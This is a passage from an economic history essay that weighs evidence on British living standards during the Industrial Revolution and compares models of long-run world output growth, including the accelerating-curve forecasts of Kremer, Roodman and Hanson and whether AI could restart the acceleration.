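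Population growth explains slow wage growth well, but it explains less well why wages lagged behind output per worker, since crowding more people onto the same land should hold back both. The lag after 1820 needs another explanation, such as rising profits or expensive food. Bad harvests and the wars with France had pushed food prices up, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept them high until 1846. Allen set these factors aside because his model could reproduce the pause in wage growth without them. If Crafts is right that workers kept their share of output, food prices deserve more attention than Allen gave them.

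The average wage also doesn't show how particular groups fared. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which at first benefited handloom weavers. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 weavers were earning 75 pence again. By 1850 only 43,000 were left. Threshing machines similarly eliminated the winter earnings of many farm workers, who rioted in 1830–32. Meanwhile, lower-middle-class jobs multiplied, and the share of families in that class rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

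Workers lost autonomy as well as money. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) contrasts two critics of machinery. The economist David Ricardo revised his view of how machines affected the demand for labour, but he paid little attention to who had power in the factory. The historian E. P. Thompson made power and autonomy central. A weaver who moved from his own loom to a mill might have earned the same and still hated the change, which no wage index would measure.

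### Heights

Adult height reflects childhood diet and illness, so it can be used to check living standards without a price index. Most height records come from armies and prisons. *Living standards and inequality in the Industrial Revolution* (Blum and McLaughlin, 2019) reports that studies of such records have found living standards falling in the first half of the nineteenth century. Even the pessimistic wage series don't show a fall over that period.

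The World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) warns, however, that evidence on past living standards is scarce and potentially unrepresentative. Height samples from the British army may be misleading because it relied on volunteers. If civilian jobs and wages improved, strong, tall men had less reason to enlist, and the average recruit would get shorter even if the average man didn't.

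A sample from Dorset in 1798–99 includes men in all kinds of occupations. The fully grown married men in it were about as tall as older military recruits, which suggests that the army records were fairly representative at that date. But the mix of recruits may have changed afterwards, and a single early sample can't rule that out.

The differences between classes are more convincing because they are so large. Among the Dorset men, height rose steadily with social status. John Komlos estimated that poor 16-year-olds recruited for the sea by a London charity were about 22 centimetres shorter than upper-class boys of the same age. Part of this gap came from timing, since badly fed boys go through their growth spurt later. Blum and McLaughlin added the heights of Edinburgh University students in the 1830s as a sample of the middle and upper classes, who rarely appear in prison records.

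Average height rose later in the century. *The Physical State of the British Working Class, 1870-1914* used army volunteers' medical examinations and found a gradual increase after correcting for biases in the sample, although many people at the time believed that height was declining.

### Deaths in the cities

Life expectancy in England and Wales stayed close to 41 years from the 1820s to the 1860s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that in the largest provincial cities it fell from 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly exceed its 1820s level until the 1870s. Huge numbers of people were moving to these cities, often for better pay, and dying younger there.

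The early city figures rely heavily on data from Glasgow, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The demographer Romola Davenport has also questioned whether industry caused it. She found that deaths rose in the 1830s, especially among children aged one to four, in many kinds of places, not just factory towns. The rise coincided with a deadlier form of scarlet fever. Cities were still far more dangerous than the countryside, but some of the deterioration may have been bad luck.

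The most famous numbers from the period exaggerate how deadly industrial towns were. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death among labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Average age at death is not the same as life expectancy. A fast-growing town full of young families has many children at risk of dying and few old people, so its average age at death would be low even if it were as healthy as Rutland. It is somewhat fairer to compare Manchester's labourers with richer people in the same city, whose average age at death was also 38.

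Infants were the last to benefit. In England and Wales, about 150 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in the 1840s, and the rate was still about that high in the 1890s, although real wages had risen greatly by then. The exact trend is uncertain because registration of births was incomplete in the early years, but infant survival clearly did not improve nearly as much as pay.

### Longer years and younger workers

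Humphries and Weisdorf used their data to estimate how long people worked. If a farm servant's pay and keep were worth £20 a year, and a day labourer earned a fifteenth of a pound a day, the labourer needed 300 days to earn as much. By this method, the working year rose from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. The estimates rely on the assumption that both kinds of worker earned about the same in a year.

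Hans-Joachim Voth came to a similar answer from very different evidence. Witnesses in court cases often mentioned what they were doing at the time of a crime, and he used their statements to estimate a working year of up to 330 days. The witnesses were not chosen to represent all workers, but they had little reason to lie about whether they worked on Mondays.

These estimates make the wage gains look less impressive. A man who went from working 300 days a year to 330 at the same daily wage would earn 10% more, but only because he worked more. Some people may have worked more to buy new goods like tea and sugar. Others may have had more children to feed, or had lost the common land that once let them get by on fewer days of paid work. Humphries and Weisdorf regard why people worked more as the main unanswered question, and it matters a lot for whether the extra income should count as a gain.

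Children worked more too. Humphries studied more than 600 working-class autobiographies and found that the average age of starting work fell from about eleven and a half before industrialisation to about ten for those born between 1791 and 1850, then rose again for those born later. People who wrote autobiographies had survived and learned to write, and many had done well, so the typical child may have started even younger. Children without fathers were particularly likely to start early and to do physically demanding work.

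Some recent work on social mobility is more encouraging. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring and colleagues, 2025) uses surnames to trace families and finds that mobility increased with industrialisation. People with the more mobile surnames tended to live in the north and work in manufacturing, and the areas they left were often poorer. This measure doesn't depend on prices either, but it reflects people's chances of changing position, which include a handloom weaver's ruin as well as a clerk's promotion.

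### Did capitalism make the world poorer first?

Most people outside north-western Europe saw no benefit from industrialisation before 1850. In a widely cited article in *World Development*, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel conclude from wages, heights and death rates that the rise of capitalism from 1500 caused a "dramatic deterioration" in welfare. They argue that welfare improved only from the 1880s in north-western Europe and the mid-twentieth century elsewhere, because of organised labour and public services. They dispute the common view, associated with Steven Pinker and Hans Rosling, that about 90% of humanity had always lived in extreme poverty before capitalism lifted most people out of it.

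In *More on Degrowth*, a reply published in September 2026, the economic historian Mark Koyama accepts that European real wages fell after 1500, which historians have known since at least the 1930s. But he argues that Sullivan and Hickel wrongly attribute the fall to capitalism, when wages were falling from their peak after the Black Death as population recovered.

The argument depends mostly on when capitalism is said to have begun. London wages in the early fourteenth century were the lowest in the whole series, so if capitalism had begun in 1300, it would appear to have made workers richer before making them poorer. If it began in 1750 or 1800, the argument fails. Koyama adds that wages held up best in London and Amsterdam, where capitalism was developing, and fell for longest in southern Europe.

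Humphries and Weisdorf's work on yearly contracts also supports him. The medieval peak in wages looks so high partly because researchers multiplied day wages by 250 days a year, when people probably worked far fewer. In Humphries and Weisdorf's series the peak is lower, and English workers had passed it by the late seventeenth century, rather than the late nineteenth as in Clark's day-wage series.

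Sullivan and Hickel reply that political and economic systems shape how population growth affects wages. Koyama thinks this comes close to assuming what they need to prove. Lords, laws and access to land did affect how much of a harvest workers kept, but showing that they also shaped the effect of population growth on wages would require evidence beyond the European wage data.

Koyama's reply is much less decisive outside Europe. Part of London's and Amsterdam's prosperity came from colonial trade, so high wages there aren't evidence of how colonised people fared. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that Indian income per person fell between 1600 and 1850. This fits Sullivan and Hickel's account better, but it doesn't by itself show that capitalism or empire caused the fall.

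World poverty estimates usually begin in 1820, so they can't settle the argument over whether people had been better off in 1500. François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson used estimates of national income and how unequally it was shared to put 84% of the world's people in extreme poverty in 1820. Michail Moatsos instead estimated how many people could afford a basket of basic goods, and put about three quarters in poverty that year.

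### How long the gains took

Richard Arkwright and James Watt both patented their most famous inventions in 1769. The gains for ordinary British people came at very different times:

| Measure | When it clearly improved | Years after 1769 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1830s | 60–70 |
| Real wages, on Allen's prices | 1830s and 1840s | 60–80 |
| Age at which children started work | Children born after 1850 | Over 80 |
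| Life expectancy in large cities | 1870s | About 100 |
| Height of army volunteers | After 1870 | Over 100 |
| Infant deaths | After 1900 | Over 130 |

Some of these dates are debatable. Clark's wage estimates, or Humphries and Weisdorf's, would make the gains in pay look larger and possibly earlier. Counting from 1769 also exaggerates how long the machines took to help anyone, since hardly anybody was using them then.

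Health lagged so far behind pay partly because higher wages could not buy a family clean water if the whole street shared a dirty pump. Cities needed sewers and waterworks, and many did not build enough of them until the last third of the century. Industrial growth helped pay for them, but cities still had to decide to spend the money.

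## Fitting curves to the long history of world output

World output has doubled faster and faster over most of human history. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each, while the one between 2000 and 2019 took 19 years. Several researchers have looked for a formula that fits this pattern, and some have extended their formulas into the future. They study gross world product, not output per person. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the long-run data mainly reflect population size.

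The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected population estimates going back a million years. They imply these growth rates:

| Period | Population growth (% a year) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BCE | under 0.00073 | about 95,000 or more |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
| 1–1600 | 0.073 | about 950 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58 | about 120 |
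| 1960–1970 | 2.0 | about 34 |

A single accelerating curve might fit the whole record, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations from it. If so, we should expect growth to speed up again fairly soon. Alternatively, growth might have been roughly steady for long periods and jumped only a few times, when people took up farming and when they industrialised. In that case, another jump is possible, but it is hard to guess when. A third possibility is that growth accelerated for thousands of years but stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, in which case the long record gives us little reason to expect another speed-up.

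### Why an accelerating curve reaches infinity

The usual model of accelerating growth has only two constants:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is output (or population), and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is always *s* and output grows exponentially. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If *B* is 0.55, output has to rise about 3.5-fold for the growth rate to double.

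Whenever *B* is above 0, output becomes infinite on a definite date. To find the date, consider *y*^(−*B*), which shrinks towards zero as output grows. Its rate of change is:

−*B* × *y*^(−*B*) × growth rate = −*B* × *y*^(−*B*) × *s* × *y*^*B* = −*B* × *s*

So *y*^(−*B*) falls by the same amount every year and must eventually hit zero, which can only happen if *y* is infinite. The time left is its present value divided by the yearly fall, which simplifies to:

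years to infinity = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

With *B* at 0.55 and growth starting at 3%, output in the model becomes infinite after 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6. Each takes about a third less time than the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 61 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they probably meant as a joke. The population growth rate has instead roughly halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968.

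Since output can't be infinite, the formula must stop working before the date it gives. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) points out that the formula treats inventions as spreading instantly, though they take time to spread. This matters little when the economy grows 1% a year but would matter a lot if it grew 1% an hour. The paper also notes that the formula ignores limits on energy and natural resources, and the ways people might change their behaviour as growth took off. When Roodman extended a more detailed model to include natural resources that growth could deplete, output collapsed instead of exploding.

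These objections rule out infinite output, but not growth much faster than today's. The formula doesn't show whether it would fail when growth reached 4% a year or 400%. Roodman therefore reads the forecast of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might shoot up or crash, rather than as a literal prediction for a particular date.

### Kremer's tests on population

Kremer had an economic reason to expect acceleration. More people have more ideas, and in a Malthusian economy better technology supports more people. In the simplest version of his model, the population growth rate is proportional to population, so *B* is 1.

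He tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. He got nearly the same slope using only the data after 200 BCE. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03, though other versions of the test gave estimates from 0.91 to 1.43.

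The results clearly reject a constant growth rate over the whole of history. They are much weaker evidence for a smooth curve, because a few upward jumps would also produce faster growth at higher populations. The last two centuries also dominate the simplest version of the test, because population and its growth rate were both far higher then than before. In that version, the line explains 92% of the variation in growth. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the slope hardly changed, but the share explained fell to 62%.

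Random errors in the data would hide the pattern. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Kremer worried more that the people who made the estimates had a theory in mind. As far as he could tell, his main source, the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, assumed that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, which would bias the estimates against his hypothesis.

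He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If each began with similar technology and a population proportional to its land, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster. Kremer compared them around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
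|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer judged that technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes their isolation as the longest known in human history. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with land area, the chance of the four regions in the table falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

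This is the most original part of Kremer's evidence, because it doesn't depend on estimates of how fast the ancient world grew. But it rests on only four or five cases, and large regions differ from small ones in other ways. For example, they have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so they might have progressed faster even if the number of inventors didn't matter.

The sizes of the differences fit less well than their order. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer had to assume that population affected growth more than six times as strongly as in his main test. Even then, his model gave the Americas a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated figure. He suggested possible reasons, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BCE.

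### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer worked with population, but total output also grows when people get richer, and since about 1900 much of the world's growth has come from higher incomes. In a technical paper written at Open Philanthropy, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman applies the accelerating formula to gross world product.

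His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people on $400 a year each, at 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion. It reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. From the year 1 he relied mainly on Angus Maddison's income estimates. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that average income rose along with population. This assumption produces at least one odd result, a slight fall in income between 1300 and 1400, when the survivors of the Black Death in Europe were getting richer.

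Roodman's main innovation was to build chance into the growth process. Earlier researchers had usually drawn a smooth curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as errors. But a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards. Roodman used the mathematics that financial economists use to model share prices, in which a shock at any moment can affect everything that follows.

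In some of the histories he simulated with this model, output explodes thousands of years early or late. One of the first twenty reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while others hadn't by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527 for simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, and 2047, give or take 16 years, for those starting from actual output in 2019. In the simulations from 2019, the chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the model is right, so it isn't the chance that the real economy will avoid an explosion.

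His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He tried several other sets of data:

| Data used | *B* | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Same, using every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
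| From 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Same, using DeLong's estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |

In the second and third rows, Roodman divided or multiplied the earliest figures by about 2.7 and adjusted later ones by less and less. These changes barely moved the date, but within each row they all ran in the same direction. If the figure for 10,000 BCE were too low and the one for the year 1 too high, the shape of the curve could change much more.

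Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was just a large random fluctuation. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated output after that. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were correct, three consecutive results that high would occur only about once in a thousand times. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, so his own test is evidence against a single smooth curve.

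The break is even sharper in income per person. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person instead of total output, *B* rose to 1.7 and the fit was much worse. In the typical simulation, income per person reached infinity before 6600 BCE. The accelerating curve for total output looks smooth partly because output had been growing with population for thousands of years before average income rose much.

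Some writers on AI use Roodman's model to estimate when explosive growth might arrive. On the model's curve, growth reaches 30% a year only about six years before output becomes infinite, since 1 / (0.55 × 0.30) is about 6. With random shocks included, the model implies a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043.

That date is probably too early even if *B* is right. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and doesn't directly account for recent growth. For output to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, but it was nearer 3%. If we start from 3% and keep the same *B*, growth reaches 30% in the mid-2070s and output reaches infinity in about 2080. These later dates still depend on growth starting to accelerate again immediately.

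### Hanson's growth eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) instead assumes that growth was steady within each of a few long eras. Hanson used DeLong's series for world output, replaced its oldest population figures and extended it back to two million BCE. In his 2000 revision, three eras fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, while the best accelerating curve had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson fitted that curve without random shocks, so the comparison doesn't tell us much about Roodman's later model.

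| Era | Years for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | Start of the data | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 | About 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 | About 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In Hanson's account, a new way of growing begins in a small part of the economy and keeps its own faster rate until it becomes the largest part. To combine an old sector *x* with a new sector *y*, he used:

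output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, output is the sum of the two sectors. A higher *a* makes the transition sharper, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers, and at 0.094 for the transition to industry, which made farms more productive and took on the workers they no longer needed.

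World output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another era arrived and growth sped up by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the new era becoming noticeable, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson guessed when the next era would begin by assuming that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Depending on how he counted them, the answer was 1976, 1996, 2067 or 2075. He concluded that a dramatic change was likely within a century.

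This forecast rests on just two transitions between economic eras. Hanson added a third by treating the evolution of animal brains as an earlier era, in which the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Growth sped up about as much between the brain and hunting eras as it did in the two later transitions, which makes the pattern look regular. But brain size isn't economic output, and he could have chosen another feature of evolution that grew at a different rate.

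The forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks also depends on his choice of formula. When he simply added up four exponential eras, the fit was almost as good, with an average error of 1.8%, but the possible doubling times for the next era were about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also a projection. It implies growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson explained that the industrial era had not fully arrived and that growth would keep rising towards this rate. Growth has not done so thus far, although industry was supposed to become the larger part of the economy in 2020.

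Hanson checked his method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow over the following century. The four-era version predicted 35-fold growth, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The three-era version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. The 37-fold figure includes DeLong's allowance for new goods, which is largely an assumption. Without it, output grew about 19-fold, and the four-era forecast would have been much too high.

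Holden Karnofsky thinks the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with an accelerating curve. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he argues that even if Hanson's picture of a series of jumps is better, another speed-up is still plausible, but he admits there is no strong reason for the jumps to follow a regular pattern. This seems right, because the two earlier jumps show that the growth rate can change dramatically but are far too few to predict the date or size of a third.

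### Ancient guesses and a one-off change

To choose between a curve and a few jumps, researchers need to know roughly how growth changed between the start of farming and about 1500. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that we mostly don't know. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

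A moderate error in one population estimate can turn an apparent speed-up in growth into a slowdown. In Kremer's figures, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the population in the year 1 was actually 255 million, 50% above Kremer's figure, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%. Roodman took his error ranges from a database that climate researchers use, which puts the uncertainty for that year at 75% either way.

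Using several data sets wouldn't solve this, because hardly any are independent. According to Roodman, researchers have mostly copied, adjusted or extended earlier figures. Published figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but their agreement mainly shows that researchers used the same sources.

Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people left more behind. These studies often show isolated bursts of growth at different times in different places, which Garfinkel considered weak evidence against a steady worldwide acceleration. He doesn't fully trust them either, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so a burst of remains might not reflect population growth.

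He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but disputes that this continued a much older trend. He thinks a one-off change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well, and would give us less reason to expect another acceleration.

Much of the criticism was aimed at Kremer's stronger claim that growth rises in proportion to size. Roodman replied that the important question is whether *B* is above 0, not whether it equals 1, since any positive value leads to infinity. Garfinkel estimated from population data up to 1700 that *B* could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both 0, which means steady growth, and values very close to Roodman's estimate. Even taken at face value, then, the data from before industrialisation can't settle whether *B* is above 0.

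The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the curve on different grounds. He agreed that the figures for the year 1 were too unreliable to show an acceleration. But he argued that a model with three eras should fit better than a single curve, because it has more adjustable numbers, and that it still fits the period after 1500 badly. Growth in that period rose over several centuries rather than jumping from one steady rate to another. In Kremer's figures, world population grew 0.33% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.45% in the second half and 0.58% in the first half of the nineteenth.

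Garfinkel answered that a one-off change could easily have been gradual, because new methods spread unevenly between countries. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population in Europe and Asia after 1500, a boost that could happen only once. British output growth, which rose in stages between 1760 and the 1830s, fits either view, because a slow transition and an accelerating curve look much the same while growth is rising.

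The record clearly shows much faster growth after the start of farming than before, and much faster growth again after industrialisation. We know almost nothing about whether growth also accelerated between those two changes. Roodman thinks growth may have come in bursts, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because Hanson's jumps also get faster and closer together and could lead to an explosion, as the curve does.

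### The slowdown since the 1960s

The accelerating curve fits worst in the most recent period, where the data are best. World output growth reached about 5% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to around 3%. Total output has doubled about three times over the same period, which, with *B* at 0.55, should have roughly tripled the growth rate.

Most of this slowdown came from population growth, which has halved since 1968 because people in richer countries have fewer children. Kremer's simple line would put population growth above 4% a year for a world of 8 billion people, but it is only about 1%. He had expected population growth to fall once incomes rose high enough, as it does in the fuller version of his model, but he couldn't say when.

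The Slate Star Codex blog post "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" plots the doubling time of the world economy against the date. For most of history, the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. In this reading, the world economy really did follow an accelerating curve, but stopped following it around 1960. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in evolution and history, reaches a similar conclusion. He finds that simple accelerating formulas fit the past surprisingly well, but he interprets the date when they reach infinity as a turning point, after which change will gradually slow down.

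Roodman isn't sure that the slowdown is permanent. Other slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and sixty years is short compared with 12,000. But in the accelerating model, time is measured in doublings, not years. On Kremer's figures, world population did not double from its level in the year 1 until about 1150, and in 1400, after the Black Death, it was still only about twice that level. So all the setbacks of those fourteen centuries, including the fall of Rome, took place within little more than one doubling, while the present slowdown has lasted for three. If growth does depend on the size of the economy, this is the longest interruption in the record.

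Jumps explain several decades of steady growth more easily than the curve does, since growth within an era is supposed to be steady. We would also expect steady growth if the acceleration had ended for good. The slowdown is therefore evidence against the curve, but we can't tell from it whether another jump is coming.

When Roodman used data up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data through 2019 delayed it to 2047. The world economy would have to grow nearly 9% in 2026 to be on his preferred curve. If output grew about 3% a year from 2019 to 2026, the date would move to roughly 2051, even with *B* unchanged. Refitting the model would probably lower *B* and delay the date further.

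Better estimates of ancient population could help decide whether growth accelerated along a smooth curve or in jumps. If archaeologists found that growth had risen steadily between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, the idea of a single accelerating process would look much stronger. If growth had stayed flat, or had come in local bursts that later died out, the Industrial Revolution would look more like a one-off change. Neither finding would explain why growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, and a forecast for this century depends more on that explanation than on the size of ancient populations.

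## Theories of why growth sped up and what could speed it up again

Many economists explain the long acceleration of growth by a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The theory also offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating, and it implies that machines able to do human work could restart the acceleration.

### More people, more ideas

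The loop depends on ideas being "non-rival", the economists' term for things that any number of people can use at once. To make a million workers more productive with computers, you need a million computers. But once someone has invented the solar panel, any number of people can use the design, as Jones explains in *AI and Economic Growth*. Doubling all the workers, land and machines in an economy should double its output, since you could copy every farm and factory. If you double the stock of ideas as well, output more than doubles.

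Kremer built his model of population on this property. Suppose that output depends on technology *A*, a fixed amount of land and the number of people, and that land has weight *c* in production:

output = *A* × population^(1−*c*)

Dividing by population gives:

income per person = *A* / population^*c*

In a Malthusian economy, income per person returns to subsistence, so better technology eventually leads to a larger population. If *c* is 0.2, a 1% improvement in *A* eventually supports about 5% more people.

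Kremer also assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, however many others there are:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × population

Since each 1% of technology supports 1/*c* % more people, the two assumptions together give:

growth rate of population = (*g* / *c*) × population

This is the accelerating curve with *B* equal to 1. The model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but in England the adjustment took centuries by most estimates. The loop therefore describes growth over thousands of years better than growth over decades.

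### When each advance is harder than the last

Kremer's simplest model treats a 1% improvement in technology as equally easy to find at any level of technology. In modern research, improvements appear to get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year, just to keep growth constant.

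Economists allow for this by adding a term to the idea equation:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × researchers / *A*^(1−*φ*)

Here *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. At 1, they make no difference to the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve, as in Kremer's simplest model. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more work. For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate, so:

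growth rate of *A* = growth rate of researchers / (1 − *φ*)

The growth rate of technology thus depends on how fast the number of researchers is growing, not on how many there are. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set *φ* at −2 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, based on Bloom's work. The number of researchers then has to grow 3% a year for technology to grow 1%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would fall to an eighth of its initial level by the time technology had doubled.

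If we put this idea equation into Kremer's model and treat everyone as a potential inventor, the growth rate becomes proportional to population raised to the power 1 − *c*(1 − *φ*), where *c* is the weight on land. This exponent is the *B* of the accelerating curve. It equals 1 when *φ* is 1, as Kremer assumed. If *φ* is −2 and *c* is 0.2, the exponent is 0.4, not far from Roodman's 0.55.

But with the weight of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England before industrialisation, the exponent is −0.62, and growth slows as population rises. With their 1860 weight of 0.29, the exponent is 0.13, and growth slowly accelerates. We shouldn't take these numbers literally, since nobody knows *φ* for medieval farmers and millers. But they do show that the loop accelerates growth only if it is strong enough to overcome both scarce land and increasingly difficult discoveries.

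### Three models of the escape from stagnation

Kremer's loop explains why population growth sped up, but in his simplest model everyone stays at subsistence forever. Other economists have tried to explain how incomes finally rose.

In Oded Galor and David Weil's model, from *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Education is most useful when technology is changing, because it helps people adapt. For thousands of years, technology changes too slowly to make schooling worthwhile, and parents use any extra income to raise more children. The growing population gradually speeds up invention. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make education worthwhile, and educated people speed up invention further. At first, rising incomes let families have more children and give them more schooling. Later, parents choose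 fewer children with more schooling, population growth falls, and income per person keeps rising.

A model in which parents switch to having fewer, better-educated children is attractive because it explains rising incomes and falling birth rates with a single mechanism. It fits early industrial Britain less well, because the working-class autobiographies that Humphries studied show children starting work at younger ages in the first half of the nineteenth century. If parents did make this switch, most did so after machine production was well established.

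Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) explains faster growth without a feedback loop or any change in the pace of invention. In their model, people can produce things with an old method that uses land, labour and capital, or a new one that uses only labour and capital. Both improve at constant rates. At first the new method is so unproductive that no one uses it, and the economy behaves as Malthus described. Once it is productive enough to cover the going wage and the cost of capital, firms adopt it, and workers and capital move to it. Land then stops holding back income per person, although the old sector never disappears completely.

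Hansen and Prescott's model fits the switch from firewood and fodder to coal, and the fall in land's estimated weight after 1760. But they assume how fast the new method improves, so they don't explain where modern technical progress came from.

Charles Jones combined the ideas loop with changing birth rates in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). In his model, population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls once they are rich. When he fitted the model to history, the loop alone was not enough to explain the transition. He found that arguably the most important factor was an increase in the share of output paid to inventors, which he linked to better property rights and other institutions. But nobody has measured that share over the long run, so he had to infer it from the growth he was trying to explain.

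Our expectations for future growth depend on which of these models is right. If growth came mostly from a self-reinforcing loop, restoring the loop should restore the acceleration. But we would need a reason to expect another switch between methods if growth came mostly from a single one.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, uses the loop to reconcile the acceleration of world output growth over thousands of years with the fairly steady growth of income per person in the richest countries since about 1870.

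His answer is the demographic transition. From about 1880, people in industrial countries had fewer children as they got richer. Higher output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer led to more people, which broke the loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas.

Population has kept growing since 1880, and there are far more researchers now than there were then. Kremer's simplest equation implies that this should have made growth much faster. If *φ* is below 1, however, the extra researchers only offset the increasing difficulty of discovery. Research effort grew roughly exponentially and so did income per person, as the equation predicts when *φ* is below 1.

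The timing also makes sense if we separate the frontier from the rest of the world. Birth rates in many poorer countries fell much later than in Europe, and some of these countries were catching up in income. World output could therefore keep accelerating until the 1960s, long after frontier growth per person had steadied.

Another possible explanation for the end of acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this with several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output, even with research as difficult as it has been since then. With the demographic transition, acceleration would have ended even if research had been considerably easier. He concludes that falling birth rates were probably the main cause, though he remains uncertain. His conclusion rests on models that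 depend on the same loop whose role before 1900 is hard to establish.

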